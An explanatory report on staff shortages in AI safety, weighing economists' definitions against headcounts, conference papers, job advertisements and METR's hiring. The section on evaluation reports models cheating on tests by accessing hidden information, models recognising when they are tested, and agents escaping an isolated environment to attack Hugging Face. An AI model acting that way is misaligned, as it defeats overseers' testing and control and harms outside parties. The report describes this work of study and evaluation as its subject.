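# Staff shortages in AI safety: which specialties are short of people, and why

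## The AI safety workforce and what counts as a shortage

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers didn't intend. The field has grown from a few hundred people to well over a thousand, and far more would like to join. Fellowships, which are months-long training programmes where newcomers do a supervised project, turn away most applicants. Yet employers say they struggle to find security experts, heads of operations and people able to manage researchers. The field may be short of people for these kinds of work, even if it has plenty of people overall. But employers may also struggle for other reasons, for example because they pay too little or are very choosy, and those problems would need different remedies.

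### Employers and specialties

Five kinds of organisation do or fund most AI safety work. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have their own safety and security teams; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Non-profit institutes such as METR and Redwood Research study and test models from outside. University groups do research and train doctoral students. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise ministers. Funders pay for much of the non-profit work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a synthesis of about three years of writing about hiring.

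People in these organisations work in different specialties, each with its own skills. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of a trained model to explain why it produces its outputs. Alignment training researchers design training methods that make a model pursue the aims and respect the limits its developers intend. Evaluators test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour and assess developers' safety claims. Some evaluators work inside the labs, and others work for outside organisations called third-party evaluators. Security staff protect AI models, and the computers that train and run them, from theft, tampering and misuse.

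The remaining specialties involve little or no laboratory research. Policy work covers legal and policy analysis, lobbying, and writing a lab's internal rules. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment and other administration. Field-builders recruit, train, advise and connect people to help the field grow. Grantmakers decide which projects a foundation should fund. These specialties can overlap with others. For example, someone who tests whether a model can break into a computer network is doing an evaluator's job but needs a security specialist's skills. Zurek also warns that hiring posts frequently ask for "research" talent without specifying whether the work is technical, legal or policy research.

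### What a shortage is

A specialty has a shortage when employers have money for posts but, over a long period, cannot fill them at the pay and standard they set. The economists Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel reached a similar definition in the 1960s, after studying six skilled and technical occupations in Chicago and St. Louis. They required that the empty positions have "budgeted funds" behind them, as Veneri (1999) recounts in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* The vacancies must also persist, because any labour market has some even when supply and demand balance (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013, *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*). Economists have no agreed rule for how long excess vacancies must last before a tight market counts as a shortage.

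People often use "shortage" for situations outside this definition, such as a workforce that is too small overall. Someone could be right that a thousand people are far too few to make AI safe, even if every funded post has a competent person in it. That belief is about how large the field should be. It gives no reason to expect that an employer in security, for example, will have more trouble hiring than one in interpretability.

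High hiring standards are hard to tell apart from a shortage because both can feel the same to an employer. Veneri describes employers who get used to a certain calibre of candidate while labour is plentiful and struggle to find it once the market tightens. If they then fill the post with someone less than ideal who can do the job, the shortage is doubtful. In AI safety, many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, by Zurek's count, and she has heard that openings for generalists often attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. A low acceptance rate does not by itself show a shortage, since a popular employer that fills every post has one too. A post that stays empty does count under the definition, but the size of the shortage then depends on the employer's standards, which may be higher than the job requires. Employers in real difficulty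 usually make some concessions. Barnow and colleagues list lower minimum qualifications among the steps they would look for, along with more overtime, wider advertising and in-house training.

An organisation that finds suitable people but lacks the money to hire them has a funding problem rather than a staff shortage. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, contrasts two organisations of ten staff that both want to grow. The first has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The second has under $1 million, which barely covers its present costs, and has had to turn away several suitable people who got in touch. Only the first faces a staff shortage. More trained candidates would not help the second, because it already cannot afford to hire the suitable people it finds.

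Finally, an organisation may have the money and the applicants but be unable to use them because nobody has time to train and manage newcomers. In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, wrote that several organisations in its survey that year reported that neither funding nor hiring held them back. It named management capacity as one likely limit. Supervision capacity is the number of newcomers that experienced staff can take on without loss of quality. When it runs out, the organisation may be short of senior staff, and the junior applicants it turns away are, if anything, in surplus.

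### Two tests that can disagree

Economists look for a shortage in how employers behave. When employers want more workers than they can get, posts stay open and pay rises relative to comparable jobs. Special education teachers in the United States fitted this pattern in the 1990s. Veneri found that between 1992 and 1997 their employment grew by 43.8 per cent and their median weekly earnings by 24 per cent, against 13 per cent for all occupations, while their unemployment rate averaged 1.6 per cent, against 5.1 per cent nationally. School districts also reported that they could not find enough of these teachers. Such reports are necessary evidence, because seven of the 68 occupations she screened passed her thresholds for growth in jobs, growth in pay and low unemployment, but she could find no reports of a shortage in six of them.

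Advocates call a specialty short of people if it has fewer than the problem deserves. Blank and Stigler (1957) found this usage in the American debate about engineers. *Demand and Supply*, a chapter of their study of scientific personnel, gives the example of the view that the country should have ten per cent more engineers than a hostile power. They thought such a criterion could be important, but noted that people who relied on one usually left it undefined. They also found that engineers' salaries, relative to the earnings of all wage and salary employees, were about a third lower in the early 1950s than in 1929. Starting salaries jumped during the Korean War, but new graduates in accounting and general business got the same increases. Engineering therefore did not meet the economist's test for a shortage over those decades, though it could meet the advocate's if one accepted the advocate's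 premise.

Employers can face a shortage in the economist's sense even when an outside observer thinks the field has enough people. Representatives of the pharmacy trade told Barnow and colleagues of a past shortage that began when grocery stores added pharmacy counters and pharmacies greatly extended their hours. Wages rose and posts were hard to fill until demand fell back. An advocate for public health could have thought throughout that the country had enough pharmacists. AI safety would have such a shortage if labs bid against each other for a few dozen specialists in a kind of research that an outside critic considers overstaffed. Conversely, a specialty with twenty funded posts, all filled, has no shortage in this sense even if the critic believes it needs two hundred people, because nobody is funding the other 180.

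Neither test is fully reliable on its own. Pay may not rise during a real shortage because the employer cannot raise it. Veneri's example is a school system that must pay all teachers on one scale and so cannot match what private industry offers mathematicians. A government institute on civil service pay would be in the same position when competing with a frontier lab. Other employers can raise pay but find it too expensive. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that must raise salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more person, and gives everyone the rise to be fair. If each earns $100,000, the existing staff cost an extra $100,000 in total and the newcomer costs $110,000, so the hire costs $210,000, more than double the old salary. Such an employer may reasonably leave the post empty, though an outsider may also reasonably doubt how badly it wants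 the person. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that employers often claim shortages that would not meet the economists' definition, for instance when competition keeps them from raising wages.

AI safety has little of the evidence that economists use to identify shortages. Official statistics put all computer programmers into one occupation, which Barnow and colleagues found too coarse for employers who want a particular programming language. The statistics also have no category for interpretability researchers. Much of the available evidence is testimony. For example, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports which sorts of people the heads of leading organisations find hardest to hire, but gives no figures for how long their posts stood open or what they offered to pay. Such testimony helps show where there may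 be a shortage, but gives little indication of its size.

### Maldistribution

A field can have enough workers in total but too few in some specialties, a problem called maldistribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI safety had only two specialties, with a total of 100 qualified workers and 100 funded posts.

| Specialty | Workers | Funded posts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 80 | 50 | 30 applicants without a post |
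| Security | 20 | 50 | 30 posts without a worker |
| Whole field | 100 | 100 | Totals match |

In a hypothetical workforce of 100 people, 70 have jobs and 30 are interpretability researchers who can't find one, while 30 security posts are empty. The researchers conclude that the field is full, and the security employers conclude that nobody wants to work in it. Each group is right about its own specialty. If a new fellowship trains another 30 interpretability researchers, the workforce grows to 130 and the number without jobs rises to 60, but the 30 security posts stay empty.

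Another field might have the same 100 posts, half in each specialty, but only 70 workers, 35 in each. It would also have 30 empty posts, but here general recruitment would help, because newcomers to either specialty could fill them. Total vacancies are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires figures for each specialty, on applicants as well as posts. It also matters how easily people can move between specialties. If an interpretability researcher could learn enough security in three months, the imbalance in the table would be a minor problem that a good retraining course could fix. If it took five years, the posts would stay empty for a long time, whatever the pay.

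### The "talent gap" debate, 2015–2023

The argument about whether AI safety lacks people or money began in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In its early days, the movement clearly lacked money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recalled in a 2020 interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, that around 2012 it had interested people but hardly any funds, and that he and his colleagues first paid themselves about £15,000 a year.

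By 2015 the movement had large donors, but Todd thought it had failed to adjust. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), he urged more people to do the work themselves and fewer to take lucrative jobs to donate. AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it thought would cover the remaining good proposals. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had won grants but might not find researchers to hire with them. Todd argued that higher salaries would not help much because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested.

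Todd's definition differed from the economists'. He considered a cause constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. This does not require any vacancies, so he could count foreign policy as a promising field for talented people without showing that it had any unfilled posts. Much of the later confusion arose because readers took "talent gap" to mean that jobs were waiting for them.

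Surveys seemed to confirm that effective altruist organisations were short of talent. 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations in August 2016 for *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), and put similar questions to leaders for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). Organisations in the later survey rated themselves 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint, according to a summary by Giving Compass, a website for donors. However, Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work, cites the writer Vipul Naik's suggestion that such organisations might simply not pay enough, though it adds that there are considerations on the other side. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that the balance between people and money varied so much between causes that it made no sense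 to speak of a single gap for the whole movement.

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours largely conceded that talk of "talent gaps" was too general. Its article *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* said that fields rarely lack "talent" as such, but rather particular skills. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers able to do field-defining work, operations people who could run a small non-profit, strategy researchers comfortable with ill-defined questions, and policy experts with the standing to take influential government posts. People who fit such narrow profiles are harder to find, so a gap might be evidence that most people could not fill it. The organisation had also seen posts that were hard to fill a couple of years earlier attract more good applicants than it was possible to rank.

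Disappointed applicants, meanwhile, offered a different explanation. In March 2019 an anonymous writer argued in *EA is vetting-constrained*, a post on the EA Forum, that the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of able people but too few grantmakers with time to judge new projects, so money went to established groups. The writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 budding organisations wanted to put that money and talent to use. One start-up had approached at least four funders; three deferred to the fourth, which repeatedly postponed its decision.

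Grantmakers who replied accepted only part of this claim. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which pays for projects that build up the effective altruism movement, had time to spare because the fund had received fewer applications than expected. The fund could support about a quarter of the applications. About half clearly fell below its standard, and the rest were still borderline after a closer look. Someone who had made grants at Open Philanthropy thought the claim was in roughly the right direction, but said the easy grants were gone and each new one took more effort to check, advise or reshape. A third commenter thought the shortage was of senior people with expert knowledge, whom any grantmaker would have to consult about an ambitious proposal. These are impressions from a comment thread, but they come from people with direct knowledge of the applications. They are evidence against the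 simple version of the claim, that more vetting staff would have allowed a backlog of good projects to be funded.

The argument then shifted towards seniority. In a 2020 interview quoted by the EA Forum (2022), Todd pointed to management "to help train people up" and specialist skills ready for immediate use. In July 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, he reported that soaring asset prices had again increased the available funding, after a period when he had wondered whether the number of people was catching up with it. Funding could fall just as fast. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. By 2023, writers on AI safety hiring were naming particular gaps. Zurek cites a survey from that year in which respondents often said the field needed information security experts. Zurek also cites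 a post by Asya Bergal about the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that was short of capacity partly because its managers kept leaving.

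## What headcounts, papers and job advertisements show

There are no official statistics, so people in and around the field have counted staff at safety organisations, papers at academic conferences, and job advertisements. These counts show roughly how the field's effort divides between specialties, but they use different categories and none of them records how long posts stay empty. They also differ, sometimes widely, on which specialties are large.

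### How each count works

The fullest source on staff numbers is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool. He then used their websites, LinkedIn pages and published work to make an intuitive guess at how many people in each worked on safety. He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, with part-time work counted as a fraction of an FTE. For 2022, he had estimated 300 and 100.

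McAleese put each organisation in a single category, so readers can add up his technical table by specialty. Interpretability has 122 FTEs, evaluation 100 and AI security 21. Another 190 are in a miscellaneous category, and 82 are in "LLM safety", which covers work on large language models. His totals are slightly inconsistent, though this matters less than the guesswork in the individual rows. The rows of the technical table add up to 629, or 604 without the three groups he marks as closed in 2024, but the total at the foot of the table is 645. The non-technical table has 489 FTEs, while his text gives 500.

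The figures on papers come from a 2026 project that collected all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, first separating safety papers from the rest and then assigning each safety paper one of 17 topics. It identified 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total. Three-quarters of them date from 2025 and 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place, so the totals mostly describe recent research.

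One analysis of job advertisements covers 3,654 AI safety and security posts from 540 organisations, listed on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. It counts the tags that 80,000 Hours gives each post to show the main skills required. Research appears on 43 per cent of posts, policy on 24.4 per cent, software engineering on 20.7 per cent, operations on 19.2 per cent and information security on 18.7 per cent. A post can have several tags, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The operations figure is probably too high, because until mid-2024 the board also used that tag for strategy posts. A rough correction lowers it to about 15 per cent.

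| Kind of work | Technical staff, 2025 (604 FTEs) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 (2,328) | Job advertisements, 2023–2026 (3,654) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 (20%) | 657 (28%) | No tag |
| Evaluation | 100 (17%) | 55 (2.4%), or 341 (15%) with red-teaming | No tag |
| Security | 21 (3.5%) | No single topic | 683 (18.7%) |
| Policy | In the non-technical count | 26 (1.1%) | 890 (24.4%) |
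| Operations | No category | No topic | 702 (19.2%) |

### How the ranking depends on the measure

Evaluation accounts for about a sixth of technical staff, not far behind interpretability, but interpretability has twelve times as many conference papers. The 55 evaluation papers are about dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the topic ranks seventh out of 17 by number of papers.

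Much of this difference comes from how the compilers divided the topics. They made red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find ways of making it misbehave, a separate topic with 286 papers, though much of it is also evaluation. Adding all 286 would bring evaluation to 341 papers, about 15 per cent, which is close to its share of staff. It would then rank third, behind interpretability and alignment training. But some red-teaming papers are presumably more about a new method of attack than about testing any particular system, so the true share is probably between 2.4 and 15 per cent. Narrowing it down would mean reclassifying the papers with a clearer definition.

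The order of the two specialties in the headcount is also doubtful. McAleese files all 40 of his Anthropic FTEs under interpretability, although Anthropic does many other kinds of safety work. Without them interpretability has 82 FTEs, fewer than evaluation's 100. But the evaluation figure covers only three organisations: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, METR with 31 and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, with 19. It leaves out evaluators inside the labs. Any at Google DeepMind are counted as miscellaneous, and any at OpenAI are counted under LLM safety. One can say only that the two specialties seem to be similar in size and that neither is tiny.

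McAleese's headcount includes only 21 FTEs in security, while nearly a fifth of the job advertisements ask for information security skills. This gap is not strong evidence of a shortage, because the two figures cover different people. The 21 FTEs all work at five small organisations, the largest of which have six each. His table lists no security staff at the frontier labs, although much of the demand comes from them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that nearly half of the labs' posts on the board asked for these skills. A headcount that included the labs' security teams could be very different.

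The paper data have no security topic. One could instead count the 298 papers on adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) and the 199 on safeguards, which together make up 21 per cent of the safety papers. That would be reasonable if security means preventing misuse, but misleading if it means stopping someone from breaking into a lab and copying its model, which takes different skills.

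Paper counts are a poor guide to the size of a workforce, most clearly in policy. Policy accounts for 26 papers, or 1.1 per cent, but McAleese's non-technical table, which is mostly policy and governance work, has nearly as many FTEs as his technical one. Policy staff write reports and brief officials, and have little reason to submit their work to a machine-learning conference.

Operations staff are even harder to find in the data. McAleese has no category for them, or for field-builders and grantmakers. He counts MATS and Constellation, which run fellowships for researchers, as miscellaneous technical research, with 38 FTEs between them. He lists Coefficient Giving, under its old name, with 15 FTEs in non-technical research. Only the job board gives a separate figure for operations. Its "research" category includes policy research, and about a quarter of the research posts also have a policy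 tag, so the 43 per cent overstates the demand for technical researchers.

### People and work missing from the counts

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, argued in a comment on McAleese's post that the count in effect covers only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety without using that label or belonging to such an organisation. The researcher said several Chinese groups were also missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. McAleese had put the researcher's own group at 10 FTEs, but the researcher put it at about 18. McAleese accepted the main point and agreed that his method would miss people who divide their time between safety and other work. He said in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, an EA Forum thread, that he suspected safety work in academia had grown faster than the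 new organisations, in which case the true number could be much higher.

The conference papers support this suspicion. Their compilers searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They could confirm a link for only about 600 of some 2,300 papers, and for only 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the result. Most safety papers at these conferences seem to come from outside the organisations that McAleese set out to count. Many of their authors probably spend only part of their time on safety, so the papers don't show that the field is four times as large as he thought.

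Headcounts can also be too high. McAleese lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, with 25 FTEs. A staff member replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks in question. Much of that quarter was technical evaluation, although McAleese put the centre in his non-technical table.

His historical figures are less reliable than his figures for 2025. One reader noticed that his estimate of technical staff in 2016 had risen from under 50 in the first edition to over 100 in the second. The reader reasoned that if each new edition adds people who had already been in the field for years, the current total might also need to rise by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his model. He now assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, and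 therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. This inflates the totals for the early years, so his growth rate for technical staff, 21 per cent a year, is probably too low.

A newer count covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. None of them would tell Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, how many safety staff it had, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Among the four labs' more than 11,000 employees, it found 373 working full time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic. Olson published the result in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* McAleese lists only 85 technical FTEs at the first three labs, 40 of them at Anthropic, and omits xAI.

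Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Glass.ai included people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and some staff with titles as vague as "member of technical staff". Growth in the months between the two counts may explain some of the rest. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that even the higher figure was too low, but again gave no numbers. The column doesn't divide the 373 by specialty, so it doesn't show how many work in evaluation or security. For the whole field, there seems to be no newer count than McAleese's. In spring 2026, Zurek listed a reasonably reliable figure for that year among the information that someone should publish.

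The paper data exclude anything that the three conferences did not accept, including workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. This affects some specialties more than others. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users, has only nine papers, although Redwood Research, which specialises in it, has about 10 FTEs by itself. Biological risk has three papers, possibly because a researcher who finds a way to misuse a model in biology may be wise not to publish it, and because some biological tests may be counted under dangerous-capability evaluation. The paper data also exclude evaluators whose findings go to a lab or a minister in a private report.

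### Why advertisements do not measure unfilled need

An advertisement shows that an employer wants to hire someone, but not whether it has trouble doing so. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A single listing might produce one hire or ten, or stay unfilled. They also found that sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open roles in a year. Anthropic probably decided to sell more, and the increase gives no reason to think that salespeople are scarce.

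The UK's AI Security Institute had 215 advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board over three years. McAleese estimates its staff at 75 FTEs, 50 in evaluation and 25 in governance, so there were nearly three advertisements for every member of staff he counted. The institute may have grown quickly, replaced people who left, or advertised the same post more than once. It may also employ more people than he estimated. The number of advertisements doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the posts were hard to fill.

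Turnover can make counts of job advertisements especially misleading. An employer with ten junior researchers who each leave after a year, and are replaced within weeks, would place 30 advertisements in three years if it advertised each post separately. Another employer might advertise once for a head of security and still be looking three years later. It would add only one advertisement to the count, even though it is the only one of the two with a shortage.

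The job board also has gaps. Many employers fill posts through private searches, probably most often for senior staff, whom several organisations say they find hardest to hire. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could do a lot of good, so the mix partly reflects its own priorities. Some entries are general invitations to express interest, with no particular vacancy.

Still, the advertisements are good evidence that employers have money for the posts. Over three years, employers placed hundreds of advertisements for people with skills in information security, operations and policy, so a lack of funding is unlikely to be the only reason these specialties are small. We can't tell whether employers found the people they wanted, because the board doesn't record how long posts stayed open or how many suitable people applied.

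### How many people are finishing fellowships

Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is three to four times McAleese's count of everyone in technical AI safety, and about twice his count of the whole field.

Zurek's estimate is not very firm, because she doesn't explain how she reached it and it is hard to reconcile with the size of the best-known programmes. MATS is the largest AI safety research fellowship, according to Ryan Kidd, who works there. It takes about 120 fellows per cohort (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), and MATS (2026) announced a move to three cohorts a year. That makes about 360 fellows a year if the new autumn cohort is as large as the others. Other programmes would have to supply at least 1,600 more. That would take more than 40 programmes the size of Pivotal, another research fellowship, which had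 38 places in 2025.

Past numbers were also much smaller. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gathered data on just over 600 former fellows of MATS, Pivotal and several similar programmes, covering more than one year's graduates. The real total was higher, because the paper included only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Zurek's figure may therefore include many short or remote programmes that are less demanding than MATS. It may also count some people twice, since a person can do two fellowships in a year.

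The estimate also fits poorly with the claim that most fellows stay in the field. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. If 80 per cent of 2,000 graduates did so, the field would gain 1,600 people in a single year, yet McAleese could find only 1,100 in total. Either his headcount is far too low, or there are fewer graduates than Zurek thinks, or a much smaller share of them find work in AI safety, and all three could be partly true.

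Even so, large errors in these figures would not remove the imbalance. McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply that technical AI safety gained about 100 FTEs a year. If the real increase was three times that, and Zurek's lower figure is twice the true one, there would still be more than three graduates for every new post. Departures also create some openings, and some fellows are students who aren't looking for a job yet. But it seems very likely that more people are training for junior technical research than the field's organisations can employ.

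It is unclear whether the same is true of policy. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and her best guess is that they produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year. McAleese counts just under 500 non-technical FTEs, so there would be roughly one new graduate a year for each existing post, compared with three or four in technical research.

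## Evaluation

Demand for outside evaluators jumped in 2026, when frontier labs promised to let them work inside their companies and American states began to pass audit laws. That summer METR, the best-known third-party evaluator, had money for many more staff but said it could not find them. This is one of the clearer cases of an AI safety employer unable to fill funded posts, though nearly all the evidence comes from METR itself.

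### What an evaluator does

Evaluations are designed around particular dangers. METR's researchers first asked whether a model could copy itself across the internet while earning money and acquiring computing power. By March 2024, when TIME profiled the organisation, they had widened the question to whether a model could carry out complex tasks without supervision. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, said they chose this area partly because it takes less specialised knowledge than, say, biosecurity testing.

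The evaluator then needs tasks that reveal the danger. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) said she wanted a score that rises as models become more dangerous and shows when a developer must take precautions. Toy games would not provide such a score, and realistic tasks can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. He told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that building it responsibly would require buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

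Once the tasks are ready, the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance on them, because a poor result may only mean that the evaluator prompted it poorly. METR's researchers look for better prompts, give the model tools and train it further on skills it would need. Models have made this step harder by cheating. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly accessed hidden information that could help it pass, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. Some models also learn to recognise a test, so an evaluator has to work out how they would behave when not being tested.

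Evaluators need statistics to turn scores into findings. For its best-known chart, METR times people on each task, fits a curve relating those times to a model's success rate, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. Meeting either objection would take more staff time. A computer can mark METR's original tasks, but a person may have to judge more open-ended work, and a better sample would mean recruiting and paying more human testers.

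A project described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* involved most of these jobs at once. METR wanted to compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money, and chose a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Its researchers interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR then ran six AI models on the problem with up to $10,000 a run. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of two models were random noise. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the models' ideas usable in principle. The project needed interviewers, engineers, statisticians and an outside expert, and METR still calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

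The last step is to explain what the results mean for safety. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act in ways their developers did not intend. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user had allowed, and what it did to avoid detection. Rating an incident takes judgement, and the evaluator has to defend the rating to a company that may disagree.

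Few people are likely to have all these skills. In 2024 METR advertised for one person to lead the building of evaluations, with "leadership & execution abilities, engineering talent, and good research direction". METR wanted someone who could write clear code quickly, manage the project, and weigh how much an evaluation would reveal against the trouble of building and running it. Legal audits may need a wider team. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports on guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, that list experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Under the guidelines, audits should also examine the incentives inside AI companies.

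AI systems cannot yet take over the work of designing evaluations. In November 2026 METR published the results of asking models to devise new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff had a stake in the result, since the models were attempting their job. But models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, which suggests a more general weakness at tasks that call for judgement. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has eleven authors, so a single publication can occupy a large part of a small organisation.

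### METR's staff, money and pay

METR had 20 employees in March 2024. It had about 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and about 35 that summer. CNBC (2026) reported that by October METR's website showed fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's staff has grown much more slowly than its income.

In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, as part of a $38 million joint project with the research institute RAND. METR's tax filing for that year shows total contributions of only $13.6 million, presumably because it did not receive the whole award at once. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main lines of research could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In the six months to mid-August 2026, donors committed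 around $71 million to METR, more than five times its total contributions in 2024. The comparison is rough, because commitments can be spread over several years.

Barnes told Business Insider that summer that METR could raise the money it needed and that its problem was talent. She said she would ideally make the team many times larger, according to the fullest account of the interview outside Business Insider, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* ("Even $500,000 a Year Can't Attract Recruits: AI Safety Industry Faces a Talent Shortage", 2026, in Chinese). Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the lack of people already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally. He also said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many people, though that does not show that any posts are unfilled.

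Simple arithmetic supports Barnes's claim about money. METR's advertised salaries went up to $503,000. If it paid that to all 35 employees, salaries would cost about $17.6 million a year, and the new funding commitments would cover them for four years. Computing and other costs would shorten this period, but most staff presumably earn less than the maximum, so METR could clearly afford more people than it had.

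It is harder to say whether METR offers enough to attract evaluators. METR's *Careers* describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but METR is a non-profit, and its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that it cannot offer shares as the labs do. Anthropic had floated on the stock market by November 2026, so its employees' shares may now be worth a great deal in cash. Some of METR's difficulty may therefore come from competition over pay, even though its salaries are very high by ordinary standards. Painter thought that clear regulation might persuade more lab employees to join and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many of the people who could fill the shortage of evaluators already work for the companies whose models METR tests.

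METR's hiring standards may also explain some of the vacancies. Candidates can face a coding test, take-home exercises, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. Barnes gave no figures for how long posts had stayed open, how many people applied, or how many nearly passed. With so many people finishing research fellowships, METR probably has enough applicants but struggles to find ones it considers good enough.

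Another evaluator, Vals AI, has grown much faster. The company, which tests how well models perform tasks from particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, its chief executive told CNBC. It may need skills that are easier to find, and as a start-up it can probably offer employees shares. Its growth makes a general shortage of people who can design AI tests unlikely. There is stronger evidence of a shortage of people who can investigate dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models and meet METR's standard.

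### Embedded evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

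Anthropic gave six METR researchers internal access in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data.

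Six people are a large share of METR's staff. They make up 17 per cent of the 35 employees it had in the summer, or at least 12 per cent if the staff had grown to just under 50. In late November METR's website named 25 technical staff, apart from its leaders, and the placement would take 24 per cent of them if all six belong to that group. If each of the six companies that signed the accord wanted a METR team of the same size, METR would need 36 people, more than it employed in the summer.

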